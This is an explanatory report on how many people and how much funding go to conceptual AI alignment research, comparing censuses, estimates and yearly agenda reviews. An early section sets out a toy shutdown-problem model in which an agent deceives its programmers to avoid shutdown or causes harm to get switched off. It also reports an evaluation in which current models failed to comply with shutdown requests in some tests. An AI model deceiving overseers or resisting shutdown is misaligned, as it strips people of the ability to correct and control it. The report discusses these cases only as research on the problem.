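# How many people and how much money work on conceptual alignment research, and how this has changed

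## What is being counted, and why is it hard to count?

AI alignment is the problem of getting a very capable AI system to do what its designers intend. *AI alignment*, a community wiki entry on GreaterWrong, defines it more broadly as the problem of making sure that running such a system produces good outcomes in the real world. The word "alignment" suggests aiming a system, which is a separate task from building it.

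Conceptual alignment research is work whose main product is definitions, arguments, theoretical models or theorems, whereas a lot of other alignment work consists of experiments on existing AI models. Its most mathematical part, agent foundations, is the search for a formal account of agency, goals, reasoning and self-modification. All alignment research is part of technical AI safety, the wider field of scientific and engineering work on AI risk. That field also includes evaluations (tests of how a model behaves) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), but not policy or advocacy.

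Tens of people work on conceptual alignment research, in a technical field of hundreds or more. Funders want a more precise figure because another grant might achieve a lot in a neglected area. Newcomers choosing a field want to know whether they would have colleagues. Some researchers argue that slow theoretical work is disappearing while money and talent go to current models, a claim that can't be settled without numbers. No official body collects them. The count also depends heavily on who decides what qualifies as conceptual research, because including or excluding one group of five people visibly changes a total in the tens.

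### What conceptual work looks like

The shutdown problem is a good first example because researchers have studied it through theory, training and tests. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked what goals would give an agent no reason to stop its programmers from switching it off. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The score measures success at the agent's ordinary task unless the button is pressed, in which case the agent gets a fixed score for shutting down.

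The agent's behaviour then depends on the size of that fixed score. Suppose, for illustration, that the task is worth 10 points, shutting down scores 0, and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. The agent can also deceive them, which lowers the task's value by 1 point and cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. Honest behaviour has an expected utility of 5 and deception has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives. Raising the shutdown score to 20 creates the opposite problem. Honesty now yields 15, but a different trick, which lowers the task's value by 1 point and raises the chance of a press to nine in ten, yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. The agent will now try to get itself switched off, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press the button.

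A score of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this toy case. It doesn't provide everything else they wanted, such as a guarantee that any new agents the system builds will also obey shutdown commands, and they called the problem "wide-open". Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, later proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. One shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later, which is a problem because a useful agent needs some patience.

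A different strand of theory studies how concepts translate between minds. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goals refer to one model of the world and which then switches to another model. It proposes building a function from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and using it to apply the old goals to the new model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when a translation is certain to exist. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about what they observe but may organise their internal models around different hidden variables, and examines the conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

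Given that each agent's hidden variable fully accounts for the links between the separate parts of what they observe, the answer comes down to two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Alice knows the variable, one part of the observations tells her nothing more about another part. The bias of a die does this for a series of rolls.
- *Redundancy*: any one part is enough to work out the variable. Almost any small patch in a picture of a bike will give away the bike's colour.

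The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Any chunk of the gas reveals it, and once the temperature is known, the microscopic details of one chunk give no information about a chunk far away. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these conditions are both sufficient and necessary. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either the first or the second chunk of data as his hidden variable, and Alice's guarantee holds for both choices only if her variable can be recovered from either chunk alone.

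By contrast, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is an evaluation of how seven current models respond to a request to shut down. Across 63,000 tests, the team interrupted recorded sessions of AI agents at work with the request and gave the agents a way to check that it was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. In a smaller test without the checking procedure, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23.0% on one of those sets. No theorem would have produced that figure, but nobody can work out from it what preferences a shutdownable agent ought to have.

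Training methods are a further kind of work, and they overlap with the others. Thornley (2025) describes a programme called constructive decision theory, which designs and trains artificial agents using simple formal conditions of the sort decision theorists study. The solution Thornley hopes for has a theoretical part (conditions on an agent's preferences and a proof that they make it shutdownable) and an engineering part (a way to train agents that meet the conditions). Thornley also co-wrote *ShutdownMod*. Within about two years, Thornley has therefore worked on theorems, a plan for training and an evaluation of commercial models, and a count that assigns each person to one category has to omit some of that work.

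adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, which proposed the split between conceptual and experimental work, ran into this at once. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long associated with agent foundations, asked where to put software experiments that test unorthodox theoretical ideas. adamShimi replied that the experiments were applied and the rest conceptual, and that the division was for sorting research, not researchers. That is a sensible answer, and an inconvenient one for anybody trying to count researchers.

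### People, hours and money

The simplest unit is headcount, the number of distinct people, regardless of how much of their time they give. The usual alternative is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person working full time for the period, or several part-timers whose hours add up to that. *Employed in R&D in FTE*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, defines FTE as the hours spent on research divided by the hours people conventionally work in the same period.

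Take four people who all did some alignment theory this year, on a five-day week.

| Person | Days a week on technical AI safety | Of those, days on conceptual work |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist at a small institute | 5 | 5 |
| Researcher at an AI company | 5 | 1 |
| Independent researcher on a part-time grant | 2.5 | 1 |
| Doctoral student | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Total days | 15 | 7.5 |
| FTE | 3.0 | 1.5 |

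The group's 4 people supply 3.0 FTE of technical AI safety work, of which 1.5 FTE is conceptual. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Labeling the whole group "theory" and reporting 3.0 FTE overstates the theoretical effort by a factor of two, and comparing one year's headcount with the next year's FTE can suggest a collapse that didn't happen.

Statistics offices have rules for borderline cases. *Personell (R&D)*, from the Basque statistics office Eustat, defines full-time staff as anyone who spends at least 90% of the working day on research, and part-time staff as those between roughly 10% and 90%. The doctoral student's half-day of theory a week falls right at the 10% limit. Statistics Finland's *R&D in full-time equivalents (FTE)* includes work outside normal hours only if it is paid. A programmer who proves theorems every evening without pay therefore adds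 nothing to the FTE total, though a headcount could still include them. This rule hardly matters for most sciences, but it matters more in a field where some people live on savings or do research in their spare time.

Both units can describe a stock or a flow. Eurostat's *Human resources in science and technology (HRST) stock* (2021) defines a stock as the number of people who meet set criteria at a particular moment, such as physics PhDs employed in a country on a given date. Flows are movements in or out over a period, usually a year. A stock can stay the same from one year to the next because nobody moved or because ten people left and ten beginners replaced them, and the difference matters in a field that depends on long experience.

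Eurostat also allows for internal flows, in which people change what they do without leaving the stock. If the company researcher in the table gives up the weekly day of theory to run evaluations, technical AI safety stays at 3.0 FTE, but conceptual work drops to 1.3 FTE and the conceptual headcount to 3. The company's staff page does not change. If theory is losing people mainly in this way, lists of organisations are a poor way to detect the loss.

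Funding trends depend on whether grants are counted when they are announced or when they are spent. Suppose a funder announces a $200,000 grant in December, and the recipient spends half of it in each of the following two years. Counting by announcement shows $200,000 and then nothing, which looks like a crash, while counting by spending shows a steady $100,000 a year for two years. In a small area, one large grant can determine the whole trend. Grant totals also leave out the salaries of theorists employed by companies or universities.

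### What every estimate has to settle

Anyone who produces a number has chosen, often without saying so, which work to count, which people to count, what date the number refers to, and which public evidence to use.

Conceptual alignment research can be defined narrowly or broadly. The narrow definition covers only agent foundations and explicitly theoretical alignment groups, such as Dovetail Research or the Alignment Research Center. The broad one adds multi-agent work (how several AI systems or people interact), theories of value, interdisciplinary research and similar theoretical projects. These definitions roughly follow the categories in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a volunteer's list of organisations with a guessed FTE figure for each. The match is loose because each organisation on the list has only one category. Google DeepMind is under miscellaneous technical research,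 so counts under either definition miss any theorists who work there.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as alignment theory. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad critiques the arguments that shutting down a dangerous AI system would be difficult. Thorstad concludes that those arguments need substantial extra assumptions and evidence, and that the technical remedies greatly reduce performance. The paper is conceptual alignment research if work is classified by what it produces, but a list of people trying to *solve* the shutdown problem might well omit Thorstad.

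A count of alignment researchers depends partly on which kinds of employment it includes. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research statistics, separates an organisation's staff from external contributors and has guidance on when students count as research personnel. Counts of alignment researchers have no agreed handbook, so each compiler decides whether to include students, fellows on three-month programmes and independent researchers (people who do alignment research outside any employing organisation). Less obviously, the count also depends on the dates it covers. A theorist whose grant ran out in March belongs in a review of the year's work but not in a snapshot taken in December.

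In most sciences, researchers publish journal articles that can be counted. But adamShimi complained in 2021 that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment research, apart from some workshop papers, and that its new recruits were a trickle of people who had struggled for long enough with the Alignment Forum, the website where much of this work appears. Experimental work fitted existing university skills and prestigious venues, and by adamShimi's account had already "completely dwarfed" conceptual work in researchers, publications and prestige. This was one participant's impression, unsupported by a count. If it is even roughly right about publishing, counting conference papers will understate theoretical work more than experimental work, making theory's share of the research look too small.

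The available sources differ mostly in the evidence they use. An organisation census lists organisations and adds up guesses of the FTEs at each. An agenda review, of which the annual "shallow review" is the main example, lists research programmes with a shared aim or method and gives guesses of the people and funding behind each. Surveys ask researchers what they work on, so the results depend on who answers. A publication count tallies papers or forum posts and their authors. Grant databases record the recipients and amounts of awards from funders who disclose them. A theorist who lives on savings and publishes two forum posts a year would not appear in an organisation census or a grant database, and would appear in an agenda review only if its compilers came across the posts.

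## How many people do counts of organisations find?

The most recent organisation census, Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025), puts conceptual alignment research, narrowly defined, at about 12 FTEs out of roughly 600 in technical AI safety. McAleese also estimated that another 500 FTEs did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of 1,100. His earlier *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

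### The 2025 snapshot

McAleese gives no total for conceptual research, but one can be estimated by adding two of the categories. Agent foundations has three active groups: Dovetail Research with 5 FTEs, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), with 4, is the only entry under theoretical AI safety research. Together, these four groups account for 12 of the 604 FTEs at active organisations, or 2%.

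| Category in the 2025 census | Active organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 14 | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations and theoretical research | 4 | 12 | 2% |
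| Nine smaller categories | 12 | 48 | 8% |
| Total | 66 | 604 | 100% |

The UK's AI Security Institute has 50 FTEs in the census, about four times as many as the four theoretical groups combined. McAleese describes the miscellaneous category as mostly experimental too. A broad definition of conceptual work would also include a few of the smaller categories.

The 12 theoretical FTEs exclude MIRI. It has the largest agent foundations row in the census, with 10 FTEs, but McAleese marks that row as closed in 2024. MIRI itself still exists, and the non-technical table lists it as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs and a founding date of 2024. Counting the old row would give 22 theoretical FTEs, or 3.5% of the 629 that McAleese ever listed, so leaving out this one organisation nearly halves the total.

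Some of the printed totals are wrong. McAleese's text gives 70 technical organisations and 629 FTEs, including closed organisations, but the last line of the table gives 645 FTEs. The table's rows add up to 629 FTEs, but there are only 69 rows. The 645 is left over from the first version, which listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. After a reader pointed this out, a single row of 30 FTEs replaced the two. The text also gives 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs, while the table has 45 with 489. These errors matter little for a field of 600, although the 16-FTE gap between 645 and 629 is larger than the census's total for theory research.

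### How a row gets its number

McAleese found organisations for the 2025 census with web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that automates long searches. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, supplied further data. McAleese then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and research, and at the people associated with that research. McAleese told a reader that the number in the table is "an intuitive guess based on this information".

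Team pages don't help much with large AI companies, so McAleese estimated the numbers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic from their research agendas and publications. The estimates were 30 FTEs for Google DeepMind and 40 for Anthropic, which at least one reader found surprisingly low. They included only teams that worked full time on safety or interpretability, which leaves out, for example, a company researcher who spends one day a week on theory. McAleese conceded that these companies might have many people who work on safety some of the time, and that their hours could add up to a significant number of extra FTEs.

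For the 2022 census, McAleese ranked four kinds of evidence from most to least reliable: web pages that listed an organisation's researchers, answers from people who worked there, counts of authors on publications and forum posts, and LinkedIn's employee figures. Each row had a best guess, a lower and upper bound meant to contain the true number with 95% probability, and a confidence rating. McAleese's best guess for MIRI was 10, with bounds of 5 and 20 and a confidence rating of "High". The 2025 table has no bounds or ratings, so readers can't tell which rows someone inside the organisation confirmed and which came from a quick look at a website.

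McAleese got the published range by adding up the bounds for each row. The technical best guesses sum to 277, the lower bounds to 99 and the upper bounds to 558. The true total would be at either end only if every row were wrong in the same direction by the full amount. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range for the total would narrow to something like 200 to 375. But they aren't fully independent, because one person applied one idea of "researcher" to every row. Excluding doctoral students, for example, would lower the counts for several academic groups at once. The range should therefore be wider than 200 to 375 but narrower than 99 to 558, before accounting for organisations missing from the list.

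McAleese then rounded the technical count up from 277 to 300, the non-technical count from 86 to 100, and the total from 363 to 400. Rounding the total added 37 people, about three times the number of people the 2025 census counted in theoretical research.

The biggest row in the 2022 table is "Other", with an estimated 80 people, or 29% of the technical total. The lower and upper bounds on that estimate are 15 and 150. An early version of the census had a row for the Alignment Forum, but a reader objected that most of the forum's leading contributors were already counted under their employers. In response, McAleese researched everyone who had posted there in roughly the previous six months and kept only those who belonged to none of the listed organisations. They included independent researchers such as John Wentworth, people on training programmes, and master's and doctoral students.

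This part of the method was the best suited to finding theorists, because so much conceptual work appears on that forum, but McAleese dropped it in 2025. The newer table lists two individuals by name, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but has no general row for people outside organisations.

The change also makes it hard to say how fast the whole field grew. The total rose from 277 to 604 in three years, an increase of 2.2 times. Excluding "Other" from the 2022 figure makes the two censuses roughly comparable in coverage, and the increase is then 3.1 times, from 197 to 604. Some of that increase isn't growth, though. The 2025 table has 20 entries, including CORAL and Dovetail, that McAleese dates to 2022 or earlier but that aren't named in the 2022 technical table. Together they have about 140 FTEs. A few of these people may have been counted in "Other", but many were probably doing the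 same work in 2022 without McAleese knowing about it.

### Checking rows against people who know

Readers with inside knowledge corrected several rows, including the one for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre based at the University of California, Berkeley. The 2025 census gives CHAI 10 FTEs. A member of CHAI called this a major undercount and estimated 18 technical FTEs, after allowing for people on its website who don't work on AI safety. An early version of the 2022 census gave 30, which McAleese later changed to 25, with bounds of 5 and 50. These figures were higher partly because McAleese counted CHAI's graduate students and interns as researchers. The differences between the three published figures probably reflect whom McAleese counted more than hiring and departures.

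The census counts 4 FTEs at ARC, a theoretical group, but ARC's website lists five full-time researchers plus collaborators. Counting the fifth researcher raises the narrow total from 12 to 13. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people, while the table lists 30.

All three corrections raise the count, by about 25% for ARC, at least a third for Google DeepMind and 80% for CHAI. The theoretical rows' total of 12 FTEs would rise to 15 if every row were undercounted as much as ARC's, and to about 22 if every row were undercounted as much as CHAI's. Dovetail's row matters most because it makes up over 40% of the total. Theoretical work's share of technical AI safety would stay near 2% if the experimental groups were undercounted to the same degree, which these three corrections make at least plausible.

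Counts can also be too high, though the clearest example comes from the census's non-technical table. The census lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, but a staff member there suggested that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, which would be about 6 FTEs.

The CHAI member had a more basic objection: McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Many academics do relevant research without calling it AI safety, and the table left out a number of Chinese groups, including some that do use the label. Some employees of safety organisations do other work, but the CHAI member expected the undercounting to be larger than this overcounting. McAleese agreed that the census measures staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the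 size of the field.

The objection applies especially to theory. An experimental group needs engineers and computing power, so it tends to have a name, a website and a budget, which are what McAleese searched for. A philosopher can write about the shutdown problem from an ordinary university post. The census has rows for several university machine-learning groups but none for a philosophy department. The 12 FTEs are best read as the staff of four small organisations that work almost entirely on theory.

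### Running the count backwards

McAleese counted people in 2022 and again in 2025, but both censuses include graphs that go back much further. McAleese drew these graphs from each organisation's founding year and its size at the time of the census, using a rule to estimate its size in the years between. The rule changed between the two censuses, which substantially changed the estimates for earlier years.

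Under the 2022 rule, an organisation began with zero people in its founding year and added the same number every year until it reached its current size, though McAleese later described the starting point as 1 FTE. The simpler 2025 rule gives every organisation its current size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, has 30 safety FTEs in 2025, so the 2025 model also has 30 for 2010.

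Applying both rules to the same 2025 rows isolates the effect.

| Year | FTEs if organisations always had their present size | FTEs if organisations grew steadily from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | about 25 |
| 2016 | 108 | about 33 |

Under the constant-size rule, the field nearly doubles in 2016. Five groups, including OpenAI and CHAI, date from that year, and the rule counts each at its full modern size from the start, adding 52 FTEs in total.

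A commenter remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, and asked who McAleese was counting. McAleese agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high and said Google DeepMind was the reason. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it fits the steady-growth figure of 25 much better than 56. However, McAleese also pointed out that assuming steady growth undercounts people in the early years of an organisation that expands quickly and then levels off.

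The choice of rule also affects the growth rate. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the 2025 data and got 21% a year for technical FTEs, compared with 28% in 2022. Inflated counts for the early years flatten the curve, and that alone could explain the drop. Using only the end points, growth from 56 FTEs in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is about 27% a year, but if the 2015 figure is 25, as the steady-growth rule gives, the rate is about 37%. That is within the 30% to 40% estimated for growth in the number of people making AI more capable, although another reader compared that estimate with McAleese's 21% and inferred that safety was growing more slowly.

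The constant-size rule gives a misleading history of theory work. It counts MIRI as 10 FTEs in every year from 2000 until 2024 and then drops it, so any trend line for agent foundations mostly shows when organisations opened and closed.

In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had under 50 people in 2016, but the 2025 model gives over 100 for that year. One commenter argued that revisions like this would make sense if McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, in which case the current count must be missing people too. The commenter estimated from the size of past revisions that the undercount was 50% to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025 instead of 604.

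McAleese replied that the new census included more organisations, as the commenter supposed, but also used the new rule. The new rule explains most of the revision. The 2022 rows with the 2022 rule give about 25 people for 2016. The 2025 rows with that same rule give about 26 if organisations start from zero, or 33 if they start from 1. So the data for 2016 hardly changed, and the calculation behind the 50% to 100% figure doesn't work. The conclusion could still be roughly right, because the corrections from insiders and the 20 older groups missing from the first census also support it, and neither depends on how McAleese filled in earlier years.

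Checking the 2022 model's forecast against the 2025 census can't reveal people whom both censuses missed. McAleese noted that the model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 given in the 2025 census as the true value. But the 604 is also McAleese's estimate, made from a longer list.

### Where "100", "300" and "400" came from

People cited rounder numbers before and alongside the two censuses, and still repeat some of them. In 2022 McAleese described 100 full-time researchers as the generally accepted figure, to the nearest power of ten. One source for it was a Twitter thread from that year by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who reasoned that about 10 AI safety groups had about 10 researchers each, or about 100 in total, up from around 30 in 2017. McAleese also collected similar estimates from other sources: about 50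 people in 2020 from a Vox article, fewer than 100 in 2021 from a presentation, and 100 to 200 and about 150 from two forum posts in 2022.

The figure of 300 comes from two sources that counted different groups of people. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), 80,000 Hours wrote that only around 300 people were working directly on reducing the chances of such a catastrophe. That figure included people working on governance and strategy, and only about two thirds of the 300 did technical research. McAleese's estimate of 300, published around the same time, covered technical researchers alone. The two estimates therefore don't confirm each other, since the 80,000 Hours figure implies only roughly 200 technical researchers.

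The 80,000 Hours figure came from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and had a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. A commenter on McAleese's 2022 census had looked through AI Watch a few weeks earlier and found it badly incomplete. It lacked entries for Wentworth and ARC, so an estimate based on it was liable to miss theorists in particular.

"400" also has two origins, and these overlap. One is McAleese's rounded total for 2022. The other is a revision that 80,000 Hours made in December of that year, which raised its own estimate from 300 to 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. It combined three estimates of the number of technical FTEs:

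- 196, from going through the organisations in AI Watch one by one
- 580, from adapting an earlier calculation by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic research
- 267, from McAleese's own census with slight changes to the categories

80,000 Hours then took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product and is less affected by one very high value than an ordinary average. This gave about 310 people for technical work and a little over 100 for governance and strategy, or about 400 in total. McAleese's census was one of the inputs, which partly explains why the two figures agree. 80,000 Hours also said that the increase from 300 to 400 reflected a better estimate, not a hundred new recruits.

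The spread among the three estimates is more informative than their mean. The two that started from lists of organisations gave about 200 and 270 technical FTEs. The one that seriously tried to include academia gave 580, with a range from 125 to 1,848. Three years later, the CHAI member similarly complained that the 2025 census missed researchers in universities because it looked for safety organisations.

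Todd's more recent estimate is far higher than any of these. In an online discussion of how many people work on different AI risks, Todd said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record at prediction) but that these were unpublished. For misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their designers didn't intend, Todd was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands". This is a judgement based on knowing the organisations, not a tabulated count, and it includes no figure for theory. If 2,000 people worked on misalignment and theory had the same 2% share as in the 2025 census, there would be 40 theorists. But that share comes from organisations with safety in their name or mission, and nobody has measured it among the people the census leaves out.

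## What do the yearly reviews of research agendas show?

A census of organisations misses theorists who work alone or at large institutions that mainly do other work. Arb Research, a small research consultancy, counts by research agenda instead, and published a "shallow review" of the field every year from 2023 to 2025. For most agendas, the compilers guess the number of FTEs.

The entries under "Theory" add up to 67 to 71 FTEs in 2023 and 14 to 73 in 2025. These totals are consistent with anything from a large drop to no change. Between the two editions, the compilers replaced single guesses with wide ranges and moved several groups to other headings, and most of the difference comes from these changes rather than from people joining or leaving.

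### How the compilers make an estimate

The latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers about 70 agendas. It groups work into an agenda if it has similar methods, similar aims or a common circle of leaders and collaborators, so the agendas vary greatly in size. One is mostly the work of a single researcher, Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts. Another, "iterative alignment", covers the routine tuning of models at most AI companies, and the review puts this at over 500 FTEs "in some sense".

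The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, up from one hour in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and in both years they warned that they weren't specialists in almost any of the research they covered. At two hours each, 70 agendas would take one person about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a grant of $5,000 towards updating the first edition.

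The first edition drew on private correspondence as well as public documents. The later two used only public information, which may be one reason their estimates are vaguer. For 2025, the compilers collected over 3,000 links, used language models to filter and sort them, then went through the results by hand. They asked 10 friends to read the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

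Errors still got through. A reader from AE Studio, which has its own alignment team, pointed out that three papers listed under the company's name had invented titles, although the links led to real work. Readers can catch such mistakes by clicking the links. The FTE figures are harder to check, because the compilers explain how they found papers but not how they worked out the number of people.

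In practice, the compilers rely on the researchers they list to point out errors. After the first edition came out, a member of a group that uses causal models to study agents suggested a figure of 4 to 8 full-time researchers, depending on how one counted doctoral students' part-time work, and the compilers adopted that range. In 2024 they left out Byrnes, whom the 2023 edition had included, and restored the entry after Byrnes mentioned it in the comments. Without that comment, a reader comparing the two editions could have wrongly concluded that Byrnes had stopped this work.

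The reviews also share authors with the estimates in the previous section. The Alignment Forum lists both the 2024 and 2025 reviews among McAleese's posts. Gavin Leech, who started the series, had earlier made one of the calculations that 80,000 Hours adapted. Arb Research says, without showing a calculation, that the field is growing by around 20% a year. McAleese's census gives a similar figure, 21%, but the agreement is probably not independent confirmation.

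As of early December 2026, the 2025 edition is the newest. The last two editions came out on 29 December 2024 and 17 December 2025, so a fourth could appear within weeks. One of the compilers told a reader that they were considering replacing the annual review with a real-time one. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) proposes a live database of how many people work on each approach and how much of their time they spend on it. Its author had looked for such a database and couldn't find one.

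### The theory entries in all three years

The table below lists every entry that the compilers put under "Theory" in any of the three editions. The question marks are the compilers' own. Brackets mean the figure comes from a different heading that year, "blank" means the entry had no usable figure, and a dash means there was no separate entry.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and of what aligns them) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
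| Natural abstractions (how concepts translate between minds) | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory (formal models of power-seeking and shutdown) | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Alignment Research Center, or ARC (formal explanations of neural networks) | blank | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| QACI (a goal for an AI written entirely in mathematics) | 3? | 1–10 | – |
| Causal models of agents | 4–8 | 1–10 | – |
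| Shard theory (values as a bundle of learned influences) | 4 | 1–10 | – |
| Hierarchical agency (agents made up of smaller agents) | 4 | 1–10 | (part of 5–10) |
| Boundaries (formalising where an agent ends and its environment begins) | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Understanding optimisation (defining and measuring it) | blank | 1–10 | – |
| "Sharp left turn" group (idealised goal-directed reasoning) | 2? | – | – |
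| Disempowerment (a formal definition) | 2 | – | – |
| Performative prediction (predictors that influence what they predict) | 1 | – | – |
| Dovetail in 2024, agent foundations in 2025 | – | 2 | blank |
| Tiling agents (keeping goals stable through self-modification) | – | – | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces (inferring goals whatever hardware an AI runs on) | – | – | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety method works given enough resources) | – | – | 5–10 |
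| Other corrigibility (obstacles to building AI that accepts correction) | – | – | 1–10 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (cooperation and conflict between AI systems) | 15 | 10–50 | – |
| FOCAL (game theory for AI systems) | 7 | 1–10 | – |
| Pluralistic alignment (representing more people and values) | – | 10–50 | (several entries) |
| Conjecture (AI that imitates human reasoning) | 11? | (1–10) | (blank) |
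| Formal verification (AI that must prove its actions safe) | 5? and 1?? | (10–50) | (10–100) |
| **Total under "Theory"** | **67–71** | **34.5–195.5** | **14–73** |

The 2023 review has no figure for ARC, one of the best-known theoretical groups. The 2025 review has none for agent foundations, either in the post or on its website. That entry includes the people from Dovetail, who account for 5 FTEs in McAleese's 2025 census.

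The 2024 edition lists MIRI's agent foundations team, the best-documented loss in that field, in its "graveyard" of inactive agendas. The team's closure doesn't reduce the 2024 total, because the team had no theory entry in 2023. In the 2025 census, by contrast, MIRI's closed row accounted for 10 FTEs.

### Adding up entries of "1–10"

The learning-theoretic agenda, led by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, is the only one with a single number in all three years. It rises from 2 people to 3 in the second year, an increase of 50%, and stays at 3 in the third.

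The estimated number of people working on natural abstractions goes from "2?" to "1–10" in 2024 and stays there in 2025. If the first guess was right, the number could have halved or grown fivefold by 2025. The range would also hide large changes between 2024 and 2025, since a group that fell from nine people to two would have the same entry in both years.

The 2023 total has a spread of only 4 FTEs because only one entry has a range. This doesn't mean the compilers knew more in 2023, because they also put question marks on six entries, worth 24 FTEs in all, and the total doesn't reflect that doubt. The later ranges more accurately reflect what someone can learn in an hour or two, but they make a comparison with the first edition almost useless.

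Adding the lower and upper ends of the ranges separately gives a total of 14–73 full-time people for the 2025 theory section. Six entries of 1–10 make 6–60, asymptotic guarantees adds 5–10, and the learning-theoretic agenda adds 3. The total can reach 73 only if all six of the "1–10" agendas have ten full-time people each, but two of them, tiling agents and other corrigibility, list only one person each.

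Unlike McAleese's 2022 census, the reviews don't give a best guess within each range, so anyone who wants a single total has to choose a value for each range. If *x* is the typical number of FTEs on a "1–10" agenda, the 2024 "Theory" section totals 8*x* + 5.5 FTEs, where the 5.5 comes from entries with exact figures. This excludes the three cooperation entries, which were no longer under "Theory" in 2025. The 2025 section totals 6*x* + 10.5 FTEs, where the 10.5 is 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda plus 7.5 for asymptotic guarantees, the midpoint of that agenda's range.

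- 2024 total = 8*x* + 5.5
- 2025 total = 6*x* + 10.5

| Assumed size of a "1–10" agenda | 2024 | 2025 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.5 | 22.5 | up 5% |
| 4 | 37.5 | 34.5 | down 8% |
| 5.5 (the midpoint) | 49.5 | 43.5 | down 12% |

Theory grew between 2024 and 2025 if *x* is below 2.5 and shrank if *x* is above 2.5. The compilers never gave a value for *x*, so the apparent trend depends on the value assumed.

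The midpoint of 5.5 is probably too high for *x*, though there is only a little evidence. Seven of the agendas marked "1–10" in 2024 had more specific figures in 2023, which averaged about 4. In the 2024 comments, Alex Altair changed the Dovetail entry from "1–10" to 2. But using the 2023 sizes to fill in later years assumes that the agendas haven't changed in size, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

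Adding up the FTE guesses can also count the same person more than once. In 2023 the compilers tried to put each piece of work in one place, but they later allowed people and papers to appear under several agendas. For instance, John Wentworth and David Lorell are named under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory in 2024 and 2025. If the compilers included them in both FTE guesses, the totals count them twice.

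### Groups that moved to other headings

More than half of the 2023 theory total came from five entries that the compilers later moved elsewhere or dropped. The Center on Long-Term Risk had 15 FTEs, Conjecture 11, FOCAL 7 and the two formal verification plans 6 together. Without these 39, the 2023 theory section has 28 to 32 FTEs. None of the five entries would count as conceptual research under the narrow definition, but at least the Center and FOCAL would under the broad one.

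In 2024 the compilers put formal verification under "Control the thing" and Conjecture under "Safety by design", while the cooperation groups were still in "Theory". In 2025 they gave work on several AI systems or several groups of people its own heading, "Multi-agent first", with six entries that add up to 40–65 FTEs. They moved formal verification again, to "Safety by construction", and listed Conjecture among the organisations with no public output that year. Arb Research describes the taxonomy as "specific to this year", which is a good reason not to compare section totals between years.

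*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists Jan Kulveit's essay *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment* as an example of theory. A year later, the review's website lists the essay under *Aligning what?*, a multi-agent entry of 5–10 FTEs that also covers Richard Ngo, Emmett Shear and several organisations. Kulveit's group had an estimated 4 FTEs in 2023, but its 2025 figure can't be worked out from the new entry.

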